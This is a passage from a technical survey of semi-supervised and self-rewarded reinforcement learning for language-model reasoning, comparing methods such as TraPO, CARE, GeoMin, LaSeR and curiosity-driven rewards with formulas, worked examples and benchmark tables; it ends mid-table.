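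## Choosing which problems get correct answers from outside

The answers in a labelled sample can test a self-reward, serve as rewards during training, and help show which self-rewards to trust on problems without a known answer. A trainer who can get answers to only some problems has to decide which ones to label and what to do with the rest.

### Mixing checked and unchecked problems

The simplest hybrid gives every problem a single source of reward. If a problem has a known answer $y$, the policy earns a reward for matching it. On all other problems it earns the self-reward:

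$$r_i = \begin{cases} \mathbf{1}[a_i = y] & \text{if the problem has a known answer } y \\ r_i^{\text{self}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Papers call this semi-supervised RLVR, after semi-supervised learning, the general term for training on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled examples.

*TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the simple hybrid on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Training on 1,000 labelled mathematics problems alone gave an average of 39.4 percent on six mathematics benchmarks. Adding 3,000 unlabelled problems with a reward for low token entropy raised that average only to 40.0 percent, and adding them with a majority-vote reward instead lowered it from 39.4 to 39.2 percent. On three tests of science and general knowledge, the model trained with the entropy reward scored 49.7 percent, compared with 52.1 percent for the model trained only on the labelled problems.

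Two later studies also found little benefit from supplying correct answers to some of the training problems. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) labelled a random 20 percent of the problems and used votes on the rest. Average accuracy went from 23.2 percent with votes alone to 22.9 percent on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 32.0 to 32.2 on a 4-billion one and from 36.5 to 35.5 on an 8-billion one. *GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) labelled 10 percent and gained half a point.

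The likely reason is that a correct answer to one problem does not show whether the vote on another is right. If 30 percent of the votes on 3,000 problems are wrong, each pass over the data includes 900 wrong labels, almost as many as the 1,000 correct labels from outside. Training on the labelled problems can counteract those errors only indirectly, through the parameters the model uses for all problems. The methods below therefore use the labels to filter the votes, train a better scorer or guide the choice of problems.

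### Matching learning curves

TraPO, the method that Yang, Zhu and colleagues propose, accepts an unlabelled problem if the policy seems to be learning it in the same way as the labelled ones. With 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems, it works as follows:

1. For the first eight passes over the data, the policy trains only on the labelled problems, but it also answers the unlabelled ones.
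2. In each pass, the method records a pass rate for every problem. For a labelled problem, this is the share of the eight rollouts that are correct. For an unlabelled one, it is the share that agree with the majority.
3. The method averages the curves of the labelled problems and computes the cosine similarity between that average and each unlabelled problem's curve.
4. It accepts the unlabelled problems whose curves are among the most similar 10 percent, along with any others above a fixed threshold.
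5. The policy then trains on the labelled problems with the answer key and on the accepted ones with the self-reward. The accepted curves join the average, and the selection continues as training goes on.

The warm-up in the first step matters because the policy gets no reward on unlabelled problems during it. If its answers to one of these problems converge, the cause must be what it learned from correct answers to other problems. After the warm-up, the answers may also converge because the policy is rewarded for matching the vote, which makes its later answers agree more.

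Suppose the average pass rates of the labelled problems over four passes are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. An unlabelled problem with rates of 0.25, 0.375, 0.5 and 0.625 has a cosine similarity of 0.998 to that average. If its rates were reversed, so that agreement fell, the similarity would still be 0.80, because the cosine of two lists of positive numbers is usually high. The published threshold of 0.4, read literally, would accept both sets of rates. Zhu and colleagues found that TraPO accepts few problems in practice, so the implementation may differ from the printed rule.

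Yang, Zhu and colleagues checked whether similar curves indicate reliable problems. The policy's accuracy was more than 40 points higher on the most similar tenth of the unlabelled problems than on the least similar tenth. That comparison used true pass rates, which a trainer would not have, but similarity and accuracy were still strongly correlated with voted pass rates in their place.

| Training data for Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics (%) | Other fields (%) |
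|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| 45,000 unlabelled, self-certainty | 38.3 | 48.4 |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| 1,000 labelled, 3,000 unlabelled, simple mixing with entropy | 40.0 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 labelled, 3,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 42.6 | 56.1 |
| 4,000 labelled | 43.1 | 56.7 |
| 4,000 labelled, 12,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 45.6 | 59.7 |
| 45,000 labelled | 45.5 | 57.3 |

With 1,000 of 4,000 problems labelled, TraPO averaged 42.6 percent in mathematics. Training on the 1,000 labelled problems alone gave 39.4 percent, and labelling the other 3,000 would have raised that to 43.1 percent, so TraPO achieved most of the gain without those labels. This comparison is fairer than the one Yang, Zhu and colleagues emphasise, which is with the best label-free method, at 38.3 percent. The 1,000 labels beat that method even without self-reward, so TraPO's lead over it is weak evidence about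 the selection.

The larger run narrowly beat full supervision on average, with 45.6 against 45.5 percent. The fully supervised model was ahead on AIME 2024, by 25.1 to 24.3 percent, and on AMC, by 62.0 to 60.0, although the paper's abstract reports that the larger run won on every benchmark. The number of labels may not be the only cause of the near tie. Yang, Zhu and colleagues cite earlier evidence that many passes over a small, well-chosen set can work better than fewer passes over a large one.

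The gains were smaller on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With 1,000 labelled mathematics problems and 1,000 unlabelled problems from other fields, the model scored 20.7 percent in mathematics with TraPO, 19.6 percent with the best simple mixture, and 17.1 percent before training. Labelled training helped this model little, so the curves from the labelled problems were a less useful guide. The researchers recommend the method mainly for models that learn well from the labelled data.

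Zhu and colleagues, who include several of TraPO's developers, later tested TraPO on Qwen3-8B-Base with 10 percent of the problems labelled. It averaged 43.8 percent in mathematics, against 43.2 percent for simple mixing with votes. Of the votes it accepted, 81.8 percent were correct, but it accepted only 12.3 percent of all the correct votes. They attribute this to the curve of a single problem jumping around, while the average of many curves rises smoothly, so the method rejects many good problems. It can also accept wrong answers, because agreement on a wrong answer can grow at the same pace as accuracy on the labelled problems.

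### Removing the wrong votes

TraPO starts with a fixed set of labelled problems. Wang, Lu and colleagues instead let the trainer request labels during the run, when the policy's current rollouts can show which problems would benefit most from a label. This is a form of active learning, in which the learner chooses the examples to label.

The first experiment tested whether wrong votes cause self-rewarded training to collapse. Three Qwen3 base models were trained in three ways: with the answer key, with majority votes, and with majority votes but zero weight on every problem where the vote was wrong. With ordinary majority votes, performance improved and then fell sharply, and the votes had been getting less accurate before the drop. Training remained stable when problems with wrong votes had zero weight. Results were similar with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, and on a set of logic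 puzzles.

Wilson and colleagues found that errors on different problems largely cancel out, but they used larger batches and much shorter runs than Wang, Lu and colleagues, who made two passes over 17,398 problems in batches of 64. That took more than 500 steps, so errors too small to matter in one update had more time to accumulate.

Deleting the wrong votes requires knowing which ones are wrong, so the third version is a diagnostic test that a trainer without labels could not use. It shows that removing wrong votes prevents much of the damage even when none are corrected, so a practical method could aim to do the same.

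### The Corrective Advantage Gap

A label has no effect on the update if the vote was already right. If the vote was wrong, the effect depends on how much the advantages change. Wang, Lu and colleagues measure this with the Corrective Advantage Gap, the distance between the advantages from the answer key, $A_i$, and those from the vote, $\tilde A_i$:

$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{G} (A_i - \tilde A_i)^2}$$

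In the earlier example, five of eight rollouts ended with the answer 12, two with 15 and one with 9. The table shows the calculation if 15 is correct.

| Final answer | Rollouts | Vote | Answer key | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | +0.77 | −0.58 | 1.35 |
| 15 | 2 | −1.29 | +1.73 | 3.02 |
| 9 | 1 | −1.29 | −0.58 | 0.71 |

The gap is $\sqrt{5 \times 1.35^2 + 2 \times 3.02^2 + 0.71^2}$, or about 5.28. If 9 is correct, the gap is 4.88. If no rollout is correct, every rollout gets an advantage of zero under the answer key, and the gap is 2.83. In that case, the label prevents a harmful update, but there is no correct rollout to reinforce.

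When a share $p$ of the rollouts gives the wrong majority answer and a share $q$ gives the correct one, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{gap} = \sqrt{2G\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{pq}{(1-p)(1-q)}}\right)}$$

With eight rollouts, this gap is always between 4 and 5.66, and it is largest when the rollouts split between the correct answer and a single wrong one. Ranking problems by the gap therefore differs from the common practice of labelling the problems the model is most uncertain about. The most scattered answers often come from problems that no rollout solves, where a label has less effect.

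Wang, Lu and colleagues also relate the gap to the direction of the update. In the simplest case, where the rollouts' gradients are equally long and unrelated, the cosine between the vote's gradient and the answer key's gradient on that problem is $1 - \text{gap}^2/(2G)$. For a gap of 5.28 this is −0.75, so the vote pushes the policy mostly the wrong way. In general, the formula becomes an upper limit on the cosine that depends on $\kappa$, which is 1 in the simplest case and grows as the gradients become more similar or more unequal in length. If $\kappa$ is 100, the limit for the same gap is 0.87, which rules out very little. The experiments are therefore better support for the gap than the theorem is.

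In those experiments, the researchers corrected a limited number of wrong votes and compared four ways of choosing them: at random, by the spread of the answers, by the probability of the rollouts, and by the gap. Choosing by the gap improved the models most, and training collapsed under the other three rules.

### Buying labels during training

The gap is unknown until someone supplies the correct answer, so it cannot be used directly to choose which problems get one. Wang, Lu and colleagues' method, CARE, predicts the gap with two small neural networks. Their inputs include the policy's internal activations, the lengths of the rollouts and the number of rollouts that reached each answer.

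Each training step sorts the problems into three groups. The first network estimates the probability that the majority answer is correct, and the problems with the highest estimates keep their majority answers. For each remaining problem, the second network predicts how many of the other rollouts are right if the majority answer is wrong, and uses this to calculate an expected gap. The trainer gets correct answers from outside for the problems with the largest expected gaps and drops the rest from the update.

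In the eight-rollout example, suppose the second network assigns a 30 percent chance that no rollout is right, a 20 percent chance that one is, and a 50 percent chance that two are. The expected gap is then 0.3 × 2.83 + 0.2 × 4.88 + 0.5 × 5.28, or about 4.47.

With the settings for the two larger Qwen models, the policy would train on votes for about 25 problems in a batch of 100 and on outside answers for about 20, and it would not train on the other 55. CARE also multiplies the advantages of each trusted vote by the first network's estimate of its reliability, so a vote with an estimated 80 percent chance of being right has 80 percent of its usual influence. Both networks then train on the outside answers, so the selection keeps adjusting to the votes' measured errors.

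The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The budget was 20 percent of the problems, or about 3,500 answers per pass.

| Rewards (%) | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 | 15.6 |
| Votes only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 26.3 |
| Random labels, votes on the rest | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 | 26.2 |
| Labels for the largest true gaps, votes on the rest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 | 27.6 |
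| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 | 30.1 |
| All labels | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 | 30.1 |

CARE used only predicted gaps, yet it beat a rule that used the true ones. The difference is that the other rule kept every remaining vote, including many wrong ones, while CARE dropped the doubtful ones. The baselines also did better when trained only on the outside labels, without any votes. A trainer who cannot tell correct votes from wrong ones should therefore consider using none. The votes that CARE kept were still useful, since removing them lowered its accuracy on all three Qwen models.

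The differences were much larger on logic puzzles in which the solver must work out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. Qwen3-8B-Base solved 12.4 percent before training, 9.4 percent after training on votes, 91.0 percent with CARE and 92.7 percent with all the labels. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the best setting kept no votes, so CARE trained only on correct answers from outside. That model solved 21.0 percent with CARE, about the same as the 20.9 percent with all the labels.

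CARE adds little computation. Training Qwen3-4B-Base took 22.2 hours with CARE, 20.5 hours with random labels alone and 28.7 hours with all the labels, which led the model to write longer answers. Getting labels from experts could be harder. In the experiments, a dataset supplied each answer immediately, but a training run that depends on experts would have to wait for them, or request labels in batches and use slightly outdated rollouts to choose which problems to label. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and the share of votes to keep had to be set by hand for each model and task.

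### Reading correctness from the policy's activations

CARE's networks work partly because a model's internal activations contain information about whether its answer is right. GeoMin uses this information more directly. For each labelled rollout, it takes the activations at the last token and keeps only their direction. In the untrained model, these directions are much the same for correct and incorrect rollouts, but training on labelled problems gradually separates the two groups.

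GeoMin describes each of the two groups with a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which plays the role of a bell curve for directions. The density at direction $z$ is proportional to $\exp(\kappa_c\, \mu_c \cdot z)$, where $\mu_c$ is the group's average direction and $\kappa_c$ measures how tightly the group clusters around it. Let $d_i$ be how much better rollout $i$ fits the correct group than the incorrect one, added up over the layers that separate the groups best. The score of a vote is

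$$s = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \sigma_i d_i$$

where $\sigma_i$ is +1 for rollouts in the majority and −1 for the others. A vote scores well when the majority resembles correct rollouts and the minority resembles incorrect ones.

In the eight-rollout example, suppose $d_i$ is +2 for the five rollouts ending in 12 and −1 for the other three. The score is (10 + 3)/8, or about +1.6. If $d_i$ is instead −2 for the 12s, +2 for the 15s and −1 for the 9, the score is (−10 − 4 + 1)/8, or about −1.6. The vote is the same in both cases, so the score adds information that counting answers cannot. GeoMin then fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores of all the unlabelled problems and accepts the votes whose scores more probably belong to the higher curve.

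With 10 percent of the problems labelled, Zhu and colleagues' GeoMin averaged 47.9 percent in mathematics on Qwen3-8B-Base, compared with 46.7 percent for training with all the labels. In other fields, the fully labelled run scored slightly higher, 70.0 percent to 69.5 percent. Of the votes GeoMin accepted, 89.5 percent were correct, and it accepted 88.5 percent of all the correct votes, seven times as many as TraPO. With 1 percent of the labels, GeoMin averaged 44.2 percent.

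Most of GeoMin's lead over TraPO seems to come from how it trains on labelled problems rather than from better filtering. In its first stage, GeoMin trains on the labelled problems alone and triples the advantages on those where correct and incorrect rollouts look alike. When Zhu and colleagues left out the second stage, the only one that uses unlabelled problems, the average fell by 1.7 points to about 46.2 percent. That is still 2.4 points above TraPO with the same share of labels.

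The filter also assumes that correctness is reflected in activations the same way on labelled and unlabelled problems. If the policy has a consistent misconception that the labelled set does not cover, its wrong solutions could produce activations very similar to those of a correct solution. The policy's activations must also be fairly informative at the start, or the labelled stage has to last longer.

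### Training a separate scorer

Labels can also train a classifier to recognise correct solutions. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (Kato, Chu and colleagues, 2026) starts with 200 labelled mathematics problems and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model attempts the problems, and each solution is marked true or false against the known answer. A second copy of the model then learns to predict those marks.

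The first copy then attempted 100,000 unlabelled problems, and the classifier graded the solutions. To select the most reliable grades, the researchers used the entropy of the classifier's prediction, which is lower when the probability of "true" is closer to 0 or 1. The entropy is about 0.06 when the classifier gives "true" a probability of 0.99, and 0.50 when it gives "true" 0.8. The researchers kept 2,911 solutions whose predictions had low entropy and trained the first copy to imitate them, without reinforcement learning.

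| Training data | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2 |
| 200 labelled problems | 26.6 |
| 200 labelled problems and 2,911 selected solutions | 30.1 |
| 3,000 labelled problems | 30.6 |

The saving is smaller than it appears, because Kato and colleagues used another 500 labelled problems to decide when to stop training both copies, for a total of about 700 labels. The test set also had only 500 problems, so each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, more than the 3.5-point gain. The design still has an advantage over a confidence reward, because the classifier learns from real mistakes, including confident ones, and stays fixed while the policy learns.

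A separate classifier takes extra memory and computation. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LaSeR*, train the policy to score its own solutions almost for free. They pick a token that the model never uses in ordinary text. When the policy finishes a solution, they look up the probability it gives that token as the next one, and compute

$$s = \beta_v\big(\log \pi(z \mid x, y) - c\big)$$

Here $z$ is the unused token, $x$ the problem and $y$ the solution. The constant $c$ is the average of the same log-probability in the reference model, and $\beta_v$ sets the scale. Training adds a penalty of $\alpha(s - r)^2$, where $r$ is the answer-key reward and $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength, so the policy learns to give the token a higher probability after correct solutions.

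The formula comes from treating the verdict as a small reinforcement learning problem of its own, with a reward for a correct verdict and a KL penalty. The best policy for such a problem satisfies

$$r = \beta_v \log\frac{\pi(z \mid x, y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x, y)} + \beta_v \log Z$$

where $Z$ is a normalising factor that is usually hard to calculate. Here it is close to 1, because the reference model gives an unused token a probability below $e^{-20}$. If $\beta_v$ is 0.1, for example, the reward multiplies that probability by $e^{10}$ at most, which leaves it far too small to affect $Z$. A correct solution then moves the token's log-probability from about −20 to about −10. The model can express its verdict clearly and still almost never produce the token.

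In experiments on Llama and Qwen models, LaSeR improved both the policy's solutions and its ability to grade them. Computing the score takes at most one extra token per solution, whereas writing out a verdict takes a second round of generation. But LaSeR's training uses the correct answer to every problem, so by itself it does not reduce the number of labels needed. A trainer could teach the policy to produce the score on labelled problems, then use that score as the reward on unlabelled ones. The labelled problems would have to stay in the training mixture, since the policy could otherwise learn to raise the token's probability after any solution, right or wrong.

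### Combining labels with a stronger model's judgement

If a stronger model is available, it can score the problems that have no answer key. This is an outside reward rather than a self-reward, but it faces the same question of how many correct answers to add. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026), a judge reads the student's full solution and answers "Yes" or "No". The reward comes from the probabilities of the two words:

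$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}, \qquad u = \frac{\log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})}{\tau}$$

If the judge gives "Yes" a probability of 0.8 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the reward is 0.8 when the temperature $\tau$ is 1 and 0.67 when $\tau$ is 2. Rewards below a threshold become zero. Scoring is fast because the judge doesn't have to write an explanation.

Before training, Shen and colleagues tested candidate judges on pairs of solutions, one right and one wrong. Qwen3-8B gave the right solution a higher reward in 88 percent of pairs from GSM8K and 93 percent from SVAMP, both sets of school word problems. They then used Qwen3-8B as the judge to train Galactica-125M, a much smaller model. Galactica-125M scored 30.5 percent when trained only on labelled GSM8K problems, 33.1 percent when trained only on the judge's rewards for about 385,000 unlabelled problems, and 35.1 percent when trained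 on both.

The labels helped more with stability. On SVAMP, the researchers trained two small models with either the judge or an older scoring model as the only reward, and three of the four runs collapsed. All six runs that added labelled problems remained usable, with final accuracies between 41.8 and 47.0 percent.

The pattern was similar on harder problems. Qwen3-0.6B averaged 12.4 percent over the AIME exams of 2024, 2025 and 2026. Training on 919 labelled problems from earlier years left it at 12.3 percent. A judge with 9 billion parameters raised it to 15.6 percent when the training set included 14,110 more problems, and the judge and labels together raised it to 17.5 percent.

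A plain mixture was enough in these experiments, unlike in the studies with votes, probably because the judge was many times larger than most of the students and did not share all their mistakes. When the student had 6.7 billion parameters, close to the judge's 8 billion, adding the judge raised GSM8K accuracy only from 69.1 to 70.4 percent. The method can therefore bring small models closer to large ones, but it offers little to anyone training the strongest model available.

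### Guiding the questions with a few human examples

So far the problems themselves came from people. Some self-training methods have the model write its own problems too, which removes another human contribution and another safeguard. In R-Zero, one copy of the model, the challenger, writes questions, and another, the solver, answers them, with a majority vote as the answer key. The challenger's reward is

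$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \text{penalty for repetition}$$

where $\hat p$ is the solver's estimated success rate. A question that the solver gets right half the time earns 1, and one that it gets right 90 percent of the time earns 0.2.

In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) add a small set of human questions and answers to this loop. Each time the challenger writes a question, their method, R-Few, shows it between zero and five of these examples. The solver trains on both the human questions and the new ones, but only those of medium difficulty, and the human questions get extra weight.

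The human examples come from WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions from the web. The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Method | Human examples | Qwen3-4B-Base (%) | Qwen3-8B-Base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 41.9 | 49.9 |
| R-Zero | 0 | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Few | About 2,300 | 49.9 | 55.1 |
| R-Few | About 11,600 | 50.7 | 56.7 |
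| General-Reasoner | 232,000 | 54.3 | 56.0 |

On the larger model, R-Few outperformed General-Reasoner with only 5 percent of the human data, while General-Reasoner trained on all of it. On the smaller model, General-Reasoner remained clearly ahead. SPICE, which bases its questions on a large collection of documents, also outperformed R-Few on the smaller model, scoring 51.4 percent, so human examples are not the only way to keep questions tied to the real world.

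The examples also kept the length and variety of R-Few's questions steady. R-Zero's questions lost almost half their variety in the first 50 steps, by a measure that counts distinct pairs of words. Variety then seemed to recover, but only because the questions had become extremely long. When Yu, Liang and colleagues took the examples from a single field, the model usually improved most in that field, which gives the trainer some control over what the model learns.

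R-Few's filter keeps questions on which the solver succeeds 30 to 70 percent of the time, because those give the most informative advantages. However, for questions the challenger wrote, success means agreement with the vote, and a vote with only 30 to 70 percent support is more likely to be wrong than a nearly unanimous one. The human examples improve the questions but are not used to check the answers. Using some of the labels for those answers, as CARE does, could address this weakness.

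### Choosing a method

When the labelled set is fixed in advance, GeoMin is the filter with the best evidence, though a trainer should first test how well training on the labelled problems alone works. CARE suits a trainer who can obtain answers during the training run. If a much stronger model is available, using it as a judge is simpler than either method. The results in the table come from different models and benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

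| Method | Labels needed | What changes during training | Main result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mixing | Any number | Nothing beyond the policy | 40.0%, against 39.4% with the labels alone | Labelled problems offset the wrong votes |
| TraPO | 1,000 of 4,000 problems | Which votes to accept | 42.6%, against 43.1% with all 4,000 labels | Reliable problems have learning curves like the labelled average |
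| CARE | 20% of problems, bought during training | Which votes to keep, which answers to buy and what to drop | 43.6%, against 44.6% with all labels (8B model) | Small networks can predict which votes are wrong |
| GeoMin | 10% of problems | The directions that mark correct rollouts, and which votes to accept | 47.9%, against 46.7% with all labels | Correct solutions look alike in labelled and unlabelled problems |
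| Lightweight verifier | 200, plus 500 for deciding when to stop | Nothing after the classifier's training | 30.1%, against 30.6% with 3,000 labels | Judging a solution is easier to learn than writing one |
| LaSeR | All problems | The policy's score for its own solutions | Better solutions and self-grading in mathematics | The score stays accurate on new problems |
| Judge plus labels | 919, with 14,110 unlabelled problems | Nothing beyond the policy | 17.5%, against 12.3% with the labels alone | The judge is clearly better than the student |
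| R-Few | About 11,600 examples | The questions and their difficulty | 56.7%, against 56.0% with 232,000 examples (8B model) | Votes on the new questions are accurate enough |

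## Adding a reward for curiosity

A reward for agreement gradually removes the disagreement that training depends on. Training on votes makes the rollouts agree more often, and a group in which they all agree produces no advantages.

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) report an extreme case in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with TTRL on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. Single-answer accuracy on those problems rose from 10.0 to 16.7 percent, but pass@16, the chance that at least one of sixteen answers is correct, fell from 32.4 to 16.7 percent. The two figures after training can be equal only if the model solved some problems nearly every time and the rest almost never, so extra attempts no longer helped.

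This narrowing also limits what outside feedback can do later, because rewards based on an answer key can only reinforce correct answers that the policy still produces. A curiosity reward is meant to keep the policy sampling less common solutions, while another reward measures how good the answers are.

### Ways to measure novelty

| Measure | What earns a bonus | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | A rollout to which the policy gave a low probability | Nonsense is improbable too |
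| Disagreement among value estimates | A partial answer whose expected reward several predictors estimate differently | Needs a value network, which GRPO does not have |
| Distance in meaning | A solution unlike the others for the same prompt | New wording can look like a new method |
| Rarity | An answer or line of reasoning that has seldom occurred | Needs a rule for when two solutions count as the same |

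Surprise, written $B$ below, takes the least computation. It reverses the sign of one of the earlier confidence rewards, the average log-probability of the tokens. A rollout whose tokens each had a probability of 0.9 scores 0.11, and one whose tokens each had 0.6 scores 0.51.

Rarity bonuses usually shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times something has appeared. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, five ended in 12, two in 15 and one in 9, so counting answers within the group would give bonuses of 0.45, 0.71 and 1, respectively. EMPO ranks the answers in the opposite order, giving the most common one the largest reward.

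Lines of reasoning are harder to count than final answers. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, tried to count them by turning the model's internal representation of each rollout into a short code and tracking how often each code had occurred. Most rollouts received the same code or a neighbouring one, so the counts hardly distinguished between them. The researchers used surprise and value estimates instead.

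### Rewarding surprise without rewarding errors

CDE stands for curiosity-driven exploration. It adds a surprise bonus to training with an answer key and limits the bonus to a fraction of the main reward:

$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\ \alpha B\right)$$

Here $r$ is the answer-key reward, $\omega_t$ is a weight that falls during training, $\alpha$ scales the surprise, and $\kappa$ sets the cap. Dai and colleagues used $\kappa = 3$ and $\alpha = 1$. If a correct answer earns +1, a wrong one earns −1, and $\omega_t$ is 1, the rewards are as follows.

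| Rollout | Surprise | Bonus | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and familiar | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Correct and unusual | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Wrong and familiar | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.90 |
| Wrong and unusual | 0.5 | 0.33 | −0.67 |

The correct rollouts stay well ahead of the wrong ones. The bonus favours the unusual rollout among the correct ones and penalises the confident rollout most among the wrong ones. An ordinary entropy bonus cannot do this, because entropy depends on all the possible next tokens and not on which one the policy chose. The scale of the main reward also matters, because if wrong answers earned 0 instead of −1, the cap would also be 0, and confident and hesitant errors would get the same reward.

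The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 300 steps on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The surprise bonus raised the average score on four benchmarks from 48.2 to 50.6 percent. Almost none of the gain came from MATH, where accuracy went from 87.3 to 87.7 percent. On AIME 2024, single-answer accuracy rose from 20.8 to 23.3 percent and pass@16 from 41.9 to 48.5 percent. The test has only 30 problems, so the single-answer gain amounts to less than one problem.

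The bonus helped only when its weight decreased during training. With a constant weight, the average was 48.2 percent, the same as with no bonus, and the policy's entropy kept fluctuating. A linear decrease raised the average to 48.7 percent, and a cosine decrease raised it to 49.7 percent. The best schedule kept the bonus strong early in training and then removed it abruptly, reaching 50.6 percent.

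Dai and colleagues also tracked how surprising correct and incorrect rollouts were to the policy during training. Under ordinary GRPO, correct rollouts were at first less surprising than incorrect ones, but this difference shrank and eventually vanished. With the bonus, the difference persisted. This matters for self-reward because a confidence reward only works while the policy is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Training first with an answer key and a surprise bonus might therefore prepare a policy for later training on its own confidence, though the experiments did not test this.

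The second CDE bonus needs PPO, which trains a value network to predict the expected reward. Dai and colleagues gave this network several output heads that each make a prediction. The bonus at each token is the standard deviation of these predictions, with a cap tied to the size of the advantage. The predictions should be close together for familiar kinds of partial answers and further apart for unfamiliar ones. Their spread did fall during training, and it was lower on the training problems than on two other sets of questions.

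PPO averaged 46.5 percent with an ordinary value network, 46.6 with two heads, 48.5 with four and 48.6 with sixteen. A theorem in the paper links disagreement among the heads to the classical rarity bonus, but it doesn't explain all of these results. It assumes that each head trains on a different random part of the data, and its formula gives a bonus of zero when every head trains on all of it. The four-head version that averaged 48.5 percent trained every head on all the data, so its disagreement must come from something the theorem leaves out, such as different starting weights.

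### Curiosity about intermediate reasoning

CDE uses an answer key to constrain its search for novelty. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also rewards curiosity, but combines it with a self-reward and uses no labels. Its method, CoVo, tracks how a solution develops by splitting a rollout into steps and measuring, after each step, how likely the policy is to give each of the final answers found in the group.

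Consistency is the share of steps at which the rollout's final answer is the most likely one. For example, if a rollout ends in 12, and 12 is the most likely answer after four of its five steps, its consistency is 0.8. Volatility measures how far through the solution another answer was last more likely. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, consistency averaged 0.82 for correct responses and 0.24 for incorrect ones. Volatility averaged 0.31 for correct responses and 0.82 for incorrect ones.

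CoVo groups the rollouts by final answer and gives each group of size $G$ the reward

$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{G}\left\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{G} \mathrm{Con}_i\,\big(\cos \mathrm{Vol}_i,\ \sin \mathrm{Vol}_i\big)\right\rVert$$

Each rollout contributes a vector whose length is its consistency and whose direction is its volatility. Vectors that point the same way add up fully, which means volatility affects the reward through how much it varies within the group, not its level. A lone rollout with a volatility of 0.9 gets the same reward as one with 0.1 if their consistency is equal, so consistency determines most of the reward.

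This comparison requires different final answers, so CoVo also rewards curiosity to keep the rollouts varied. The curiosity reward is the surprise of each reasoning step, minus a penalty that grows when the token probabilities are very uneven, to stop a few extremely unlikely tokens from dominating the score. CoVo adds the two rewards without a cap or a decay.

The researchers trained language models on mathematics problems with each reward separately and with both together. The table shows average scores across seven tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

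| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (%) | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.8 | 41.8 |
| Curiosity only | 47.1 | 36.1 |
| Consistency only | 53.9 | 45.2 |
| Both | 55.0 | 45.6 |

Training with the curiosity reward alone lowered both models' scores on all seven tests. Adding it to the consistency reward helped a little. On the Qwen model, much of the improvement came from AMC, where the model solved two more of the 40 problems, and the average gain on the other six tests was 0.4 points. On the Llama model, adding curiosity raised four scores and lowered three. CoVo's results on these models are therefore mainly evidence for the consistency reward.

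### Letting the majority select and novelty vary

Zhou and colleagues' method, EVOL-RL, keeps the reward for curiosity from competing with the vote. The vote determines whether a rollout's reward is positive or negative, and novelty determines only its size.

The method first turns the reasoning of each rollout into a vector, called an embedding, so that similar solutions have similar vectors. The novelty of rollout $i$ is

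$$u_i = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar s_i + m_i\right)$$

where $\bar s_i$ is its average similarity to the rollouts on the same side of the vote and $m_i$ is its similarity to the closest rollout of all. The first term detects solutions that follow the common pattern, and the second detects near-copies. The method then rescales the novelty scores to run from 0 to 1, separately for the majority and the minority, and assigns

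$$r_i = \begin{cases} 0.5 + 0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if the rollout agrees with the majority} \\ -1 + 0.5\,\tilde u_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

where $\tilde u_i$ is the rescaled score. A rollout without a valid numerical answer gets −1.

In the group of eight, suppose the five rollouts ending in 12 have rescaled scores of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and the other three have 0, 0.5 and 1. The majority's advantages then range from +0.50 to +1.19, while a plain vote would give each +0.77. The minority's range from −1.59 to −0.90, while a plain vote would give each −1.29. If 15 is correct, the update still makes it less likely, but an unusual solution ending in 15 is penalized less than a routine one.

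EVOL-RL relies on embeddings, although Dai and colleagues found them too coarse to count lines of reasoning. The two findings are compatible because a count treats all solutions with the same code as identical, while EVOL-RL compares solutions to the same problem and scales even small differences to fill the full range of the bonus. This scaling makes the signal usable, but it can also turn trivial differences in wording into large differences in reward.

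Two further changes support the reward. An entropy bonus keeps the policy's token choices varied, and a higher upper clipping limit lets rare rollouts with large advantages gain more probability in one update. Zhou and colleagues removed each part in turn. The table gives single-answer accuracy and pass@16 for Qwen3-4B-Base after training without labels on MATH-500.

| Method | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
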